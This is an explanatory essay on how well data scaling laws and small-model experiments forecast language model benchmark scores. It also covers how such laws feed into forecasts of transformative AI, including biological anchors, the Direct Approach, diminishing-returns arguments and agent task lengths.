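Developers often need to know which dataset will produce the better model, rather than the model's exact score. The second project, *DataDecide* by Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tested how well results from small models predict this. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which one gave the better average score at 1 billion parameters.

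Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs. Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of scaling law, including the two-step method and a direct fit from compute to accuracy. None led to better decisions than the simple comparison for the same amount of compute.

This result is surprising because a comparison at one size is bound to fail when two curves cross, and the measured curves crossed often. The fitted curves apparently added more error than they removed. All the models had 100 tokens per parameter, but this probably does not explain the result, since the forecasts were for models with the same ratio.

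Changing the score used for the small models helped more. When Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer, small models predicted over 80% of decisions correctly on several benchmarks, using 0.01% of the large models' compute. These included two coding benchmarks on which the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for prediction. The change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and near the full amount of compute, accuracy became the better predictor.

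### Predicting the score directly

The main reply to these doubts is *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025). They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and found a simple law that relates benchmark scores directly to training compute, without first predicting loss. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the negative logarithm of the score falls as a power of compute. For multiple-choice benchmarks, they first rescaled the score so that random guessing counts as zero.

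The ten-token example suggests why this could work. In that example, the negative logarithm of the score is exactly ten times the loss per token, so if the loss follows a power law with no floor, the negative logarithm of the score does too. Krajewski and colleagues offer no explanation, and real benchmarks, unlike the example, mix questions of different lengths and difficulties.

The direct law, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Over 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison on runs from the same study, two versions of the two-step method had about three times the error of the direct law.

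A second formula separates data from model size:

−log(score) = A D^(−b) + B N^(−β)

Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points. This version is more useful for deciding whether to collect more text, because it predicts how extra tokens would affect a model of fixed size. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a similar power law to a different transformation of accuracy, on several benchmarks and at 20 tokens per parameter.

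Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from data and model size. But they extrapolated much further, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that their law is reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task, and that it applies to one mix of training text. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

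### Pooling many models

Another approach uses models that other developers have trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. Three weighted combinations of the scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. Within each family, these combinations rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but the families differed in how much ability they gained from a given amount of compute.

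Ruan and colleagues used the three combinations to predict scores on other tasks, fitting S-curves to weaker models and testing them on stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, scores rose smoothly but steeply. Data from models that scored only slightly above guessing was often enough to predict where the rise would happen. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas and, four months later, found that they predicted the scores of 20 new models well, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

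The method also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, but this is weaker evidence because the test sets contained only one or two models. The predictions require a model's scores on other benchmarks, so a developer who has not yet trained the model must forecast those scores first.

### Using more than a right-or-wrong score

Several methods from 2026 use more information from each model. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the first 20% of its training run and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves that convert average loss into accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave the S-curves the true future loss, so all of the curves' error came from the conversion.

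On eight of ten groups of tasks, a version of the network given the average loss instead of individual token losses predicted worse than one given only past accuracy. This is good evidence that averaging discards useful information. But the method forecasts the later part of a run that has already begun, so it cannot replace a pilot.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of expert solutions, for example how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right steps well. The paper combines 80 such measures to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.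 The paper's forecasts of accuracy during training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, had about half the error of existing methods.

The longest of the new forecasts, in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), covers a thousandfold increase in compute. The paper deals with benchmarks on which every small model scores near zero, which leaves no trend to fit. The researchers make the benchmark easier by giving the models hints, such as a worked solution with some of its words hidden. Without hints, models in their series scored close to zero on GSM8K until they had used about 10^22 operations. When shown half of the words of the solution, models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

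Larger hints raised scores in much the same way as larger models did, so Van Adrichem and colleagues could fit one S-curve to compute and hint level together, then set the hint to zero to predict scores on the original benchmark. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. The prediction from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

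That forecast covered a single large model and used the most demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger model that can see the solution influences each token. More convincing evidence comes from results across several model families and three benchmarks, where hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The method assumes that the exchange rate between hints and compute stays the same at larger scales. It also usually needs worked solutions, which may not exist for the capabilities that people most want to forecast.

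### Where the forecasts have held

Forecasts have been most reliable when the extrapolation is short, the training recipe is unchanged, and the scores are averaged over many questions or tasks. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores could vary by about 2 points between billion-parameter models differing only in random seed, so forecast errors of that size are close to the best anyone could expect. Trends are also clearer across dozens of benchmarks together than on single ones, according to a finding by Gadre that Schaeffer and colleagues cite.

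Forecasts across large increases in compute have also succeeded, but mostly for scores well suited to forecasting. Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, and on individual problems larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

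An otherwise good forecast can fail when the training recipe changes. When Hu and colleagues applied their S-curves to new model families, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of familiar models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of models that had received further training after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed, then checked whether that estimate still held for models released in the following months.

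On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the line more often than intended, and the line kept rising. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the same range of compute, so larger training runs cannot explain the rise. It probably came from better training methods, which a curve fitted to older models does not reflect.

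## Data scaling laws in forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters have used data scaling laws to estimate when AI will be able to do most human work. They extend the laws to models thousands of times larger than those originally measured, and then have to assume what such models could do. Critics have used the same laws to argue that progress will soon become unaffordable.

### Biological anchors

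Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose impact would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to how large the model would have to be. The versions of the estimate with the most weight use this formula:

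training compute = F × H × K N^a

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra put it at about 10^16, ten times the central estimate for the brain. N is the number of parameters, which comes to about 3 × 10^14 because the ratio of operations to parameters is fairly steady across existing networks. K N^a is the number of training examples, and H is the number of seconds of experience in each.

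The exponent a represents the data scaling law, and Cotra estimated it at about 0.8 from learning theory and published experiments. With that exponent, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs 1,000^0.8, or 251, times as much data. The model in the forecast would have about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Two years later, the Chinchilla study concluded that data should grow in proportion to parameters, so a model 1,000 times larger should have 1,000 times the data. That is four times Cotra's figure, so training would take four times the compute. In a discussion started by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger would need ten times as much compute under the new rule as under the old one. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone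 who relied on this part of it.

The rule that D should grow in proportion to N is approximate. In the Chinchilla formula, loss for a given compute budget is lowest when D grows as N^(β/b), so how fast D should grow depends on the ratio of two measured exponents.

| Source of the exponent | a | Data for a model 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 0.8 | 251 times |
| Chinchilla's proportional rule | 1 | 1,000 times |
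| Original Chinchilla formula (0.34/0.28) | 1.21 | about 4,400 times |
| Re-estimated formula (0.35/0.37) | 0.95 | about 700 times |

The Chinchilla exponents describe how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data, not how much data a model needs to become transformative. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to Hilton that Chinchilla should bring the date of transformative AI forward, because it showed how to reach any given loss with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real date, but said that Cotra's method gives the opposite answer because it fixes N by comparison with the brain. Finding that a model of that size should have more data therefore raises the estimate, even if the same finding makes smaller models better. nostalgebraist added that Cotra had used a broad range of values for a, which already included proportional growth.

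The exponent mattered less than other inputs. For Cotra, the biggest source of uncertainty was H, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. H could range from one second to several years. The median forecast was 2052, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to about 50,000-fold over ten years. The fourfold change from Chinchilla would delay the forecast by only about a year at the growth rate Cotra expected.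 When John Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from image classifiers. The compute needed to match a 2012 result on ImageNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, and Cotra assumed that progress on a transformative model would be slower. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task by 2019.

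### The Direct Approach

Researchers at Epoch AI proposed a method that does not depend on the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how low a language model's loss must be before an expert cannot tell its writing from a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, has four steps:

1. Suppose that the floor E is the true entropy of human text. The excess loss, L − E, is then roughly the evidence that an ideal judge gains from each token about whether a person or the model wrote it.
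2. Moving from even odds to 90% confidence takes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats of evidence. An ideal judge therefore needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens.
3. Human judges use evidence less efficiently, so they need S times as many tokens. Epoch AI staff put this slowdown factor at between about 10 and 290.
4. The forecaster chooses the length k over which the model must pass as human, then uses the Chinchilla formula to find how much compute would lower the loss enough.

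The middle steps give k = 2.2S/(L − E). Halving the excess loss, L − E, therefore doubles k, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also notes. If the model is large enough, doubling the length it can imitate takes about 12 times as much data under the original Chinchilla fit and about 6.5 times as much under the re-estimate.

Suppose S is 50 and the model must pass for 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper. Its excess loss can then be at most 0.011 nats. If limited data accounts for half of that, training would take about 100,000 times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens under the original fit, or about 1,200 times under the re-estimate. Both amounts exceed the estimated stock of public human text. The large gap is consistent with the finding in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* that correcting the Chinchilla fit shortens the method's timelines.

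The method infers ability from imitation by assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". If experts cannot tell a model's research papers from real ones, the model must be able to do whatever the papers demonstrate. The reverse is not true, since a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no human would use. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the compute needed for a transformative model, and much less could be enough. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) accurately describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

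The assumption about competence is fairly plausible. I find the assumption about E much weaker, because a fitted floor is only the loss that one family of models seems to approach. If the true entropy of text were 0.02 nats below the fitted floor, a judge with S = 50 would recognise the model after about 5,500 tokens, however much data it had trained on. No amount of compute would then let this kind of model go unrecognised for 10,000 tokens, so the method would give no bound. The floors in the two Chinchilla fits differ by more than six times that 0.02-nat gap.

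Barnett and Besiroglu consider k an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law, and give it a range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens. They suggest testing the method on chess and Go by comparing its bounds with the compute actually needed. Epoch AI converts a bound into a date by adding projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress was the input that had made Cotra's forecast inaccurate.

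### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same laws in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025). With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 for compute, halving a language model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the data required grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy. Ord accepts that better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of about three each year, but argues that they lower the curve of loss against compute without making it steeper.

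Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with numerical simulations. The error of a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages random samples, falls with an exponent of 1/2, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times the computing. With an exponent of 0.1, the same reduction takes ten billion times the computing. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

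These calculations are correct for a formula with no floor. But if the floor is 1.7 or 1.8 nats, a model with a loss of 3 nats could not halve its loss to 1.5 nats, even with perfect predictions, so the large multipliers are for an impossible target.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that a floor makes the problem worse, because the slope of total loss on log-log axes becomes much smaller than Chinchilla's exponent of about 1/3 as the loss nears its floor. The slope does shrink, but a perfect predictor would have a slope of zero, so a small slope is not evidence of poor predictions. At 1.4 trillion tokens and unlimited model size, the re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives a slope of 0.015, yet 6.5 times the data would halve the loss above the floor.

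Succi and colleagues also use Sharma and Kaplan's formula to argue that any data with more than 40 intrinsic dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. This reverses the inequality, because 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent.

The more important question is how much a given reduction in loss is worth. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss is not a true measure of a language model's errors and a slightly wrong next word often does no harm. Ord thinks financial returns could grow quickly while measures of quality improve slowly.

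### Small gains over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that small gains in accuracy can be very valuable on long tasks. As in the earlier example of ten-token answers, suppose that the model gets each step right independently with probability p and that one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

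H = ln s / ln p

The table shows how the length changes as the error per step falls, and how much data each reduction in error would take if the error followed a power law with no floor.

| Error per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Data needed if b = 0.1 | Data needed if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 1,024 times | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 693 | 10 billion times | about 2,200 times |

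Sinha and colleagues are right that a half-point gain in accuracy can double the length of the tasks a model can complete. But this does not improve the returns to data, because task length grows as n^b, where n is the amount of training data and b is the same small exponent that governs the fall in error. The ten billion in the bottom row is the figure Coveney and Succi gave for a tenfold cut in error. The two groups describe the same curve but disagree about how much a longer task is worth.

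Task lengths have grown much faster than this calculation implies. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months. Ord puts the growth in compute at fourfold a year, or about 2.2-fold in seven months. Even if training data had grown that fast, an exponent of 0.1 would have lengthened tasks by only about 8% in that time, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than more data.

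The assumption of independent steps also fails. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per step, far higher than the rate on the first step.

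The models' own earlier mistakes caused part of the decline. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. The experiments varied model size and reasoning but not training data, so they do not measure the return to more data.

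Studies of agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, suggest the opposite. Ord first suggested a constant failure rate in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord revised this view because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change over time, and found that the rate fell as tasks went on. One possible reason is that an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is probably on a task it can do.

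This makes the optimistic argument stronger for tasks that a model completes half the time. With Hamilton's typical shape value of 0.6, halving the failure rate throughout a task multiplies the length of these tasks by 3.2 instead of 2. If the failure rate fell with b = 0.1, doubling the length would take 64 times the data instead of 1,024 times.

But the same curve is discouraging for work that has to be reliable. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while the Weibull curve implies 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. Another formula fits slightly better and gives a task length 20 times as long as the Weibull estimate, so Ord considers estimates for 99% success deeply uncertain.

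### Gains that do not come from more text

Researchers derive data scaling laws by holding the training method fixed and measuring the model's predictions directly. Developers have found several ways to improve a model's results without more pretraining text.

One way to improve a model's performance without more pretraining data is to let it compute for longer before it answers. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add four numbers when it had to give the total immediately. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could handle more than 100. Both models would be at the same point on a curve based on pretraining data.

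When a program can check the answers, repeated attempts also help. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 independent attempts, with no further training.

Reinforcement learning, which also helped to produce R1, trains a model on scored attempts at tasks. The model generates the attempts itself, so the supply of human text does not limit their number. But this method also has diminishing returns. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's view that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining or longer computation at answer time. It also warns that the cost of having agents do longer tasks may be growing faster than the length of the tasks.

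Tools can eliminate some errors. A short program could keep the running total in Sinha and colleagues' task for a million steps without a mistake. The model would still have to choose the right tool and give it the right input, so its error rate would depend on different, and usually fewer, steps.

Better algorithms and network designs lower the learning curve, and some may also make it steeper. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) conjectures that progress resembles a staircase, in which a change of design makes new gains possible and further scaling then achieves them. On this view, a plateau applies only to a particular task, design and range of budgets. Testing the conjecture would require matched experiments before and after a change of design.

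### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

More text of the same kind is very unlikely to explain the rise. In the example of independent steps, the negative logarithm of the score is proportional to the error per step when that error is small. The negative logarithm fell from 3.0 to 0.024, a factor of about 120. If the error has no floor and the data exponent is 0.37, the larger of the two Chinchilla estimates, a reduction that large would require several hundred thousand times as much data. With an exponent of 0.1, it would require more than 10^20 times as much.

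A data scaling law predicts how loss changes with the amount of data when the training method stays the same, so the result does not refute one. Leading models changed in many other ways during those fourteen months. Loss on ordinary text could have followed its old curve while reasoning, reinforcement learning and longer computation raised the score. The problems in Tier 4 also changed between the two results.

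Nobody could have predicted the score from a data law in July 2025 either. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, a forecaster would have needed a reliable way to convert loss into scores on these problems, and the best models still solved too few of them to fit that conversion. The forecaster would also have had to predict the gains from new training methods and from extra computation at answer time, which the data law doesn't include.

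Coveney and Succi's paper appeared in the same month that Tier 4 launched. It explicitly left out reasoning models, so the later scores do not contradict its calculations about scaling up pretraining. The scores do show that those calculations were of little use for predicting the next year of progress in mathematics. To test a data law itself, researchers would have to train the same model in the same way on different amounts of text and compare the losses, and benchmark scores do not provide that comparison.
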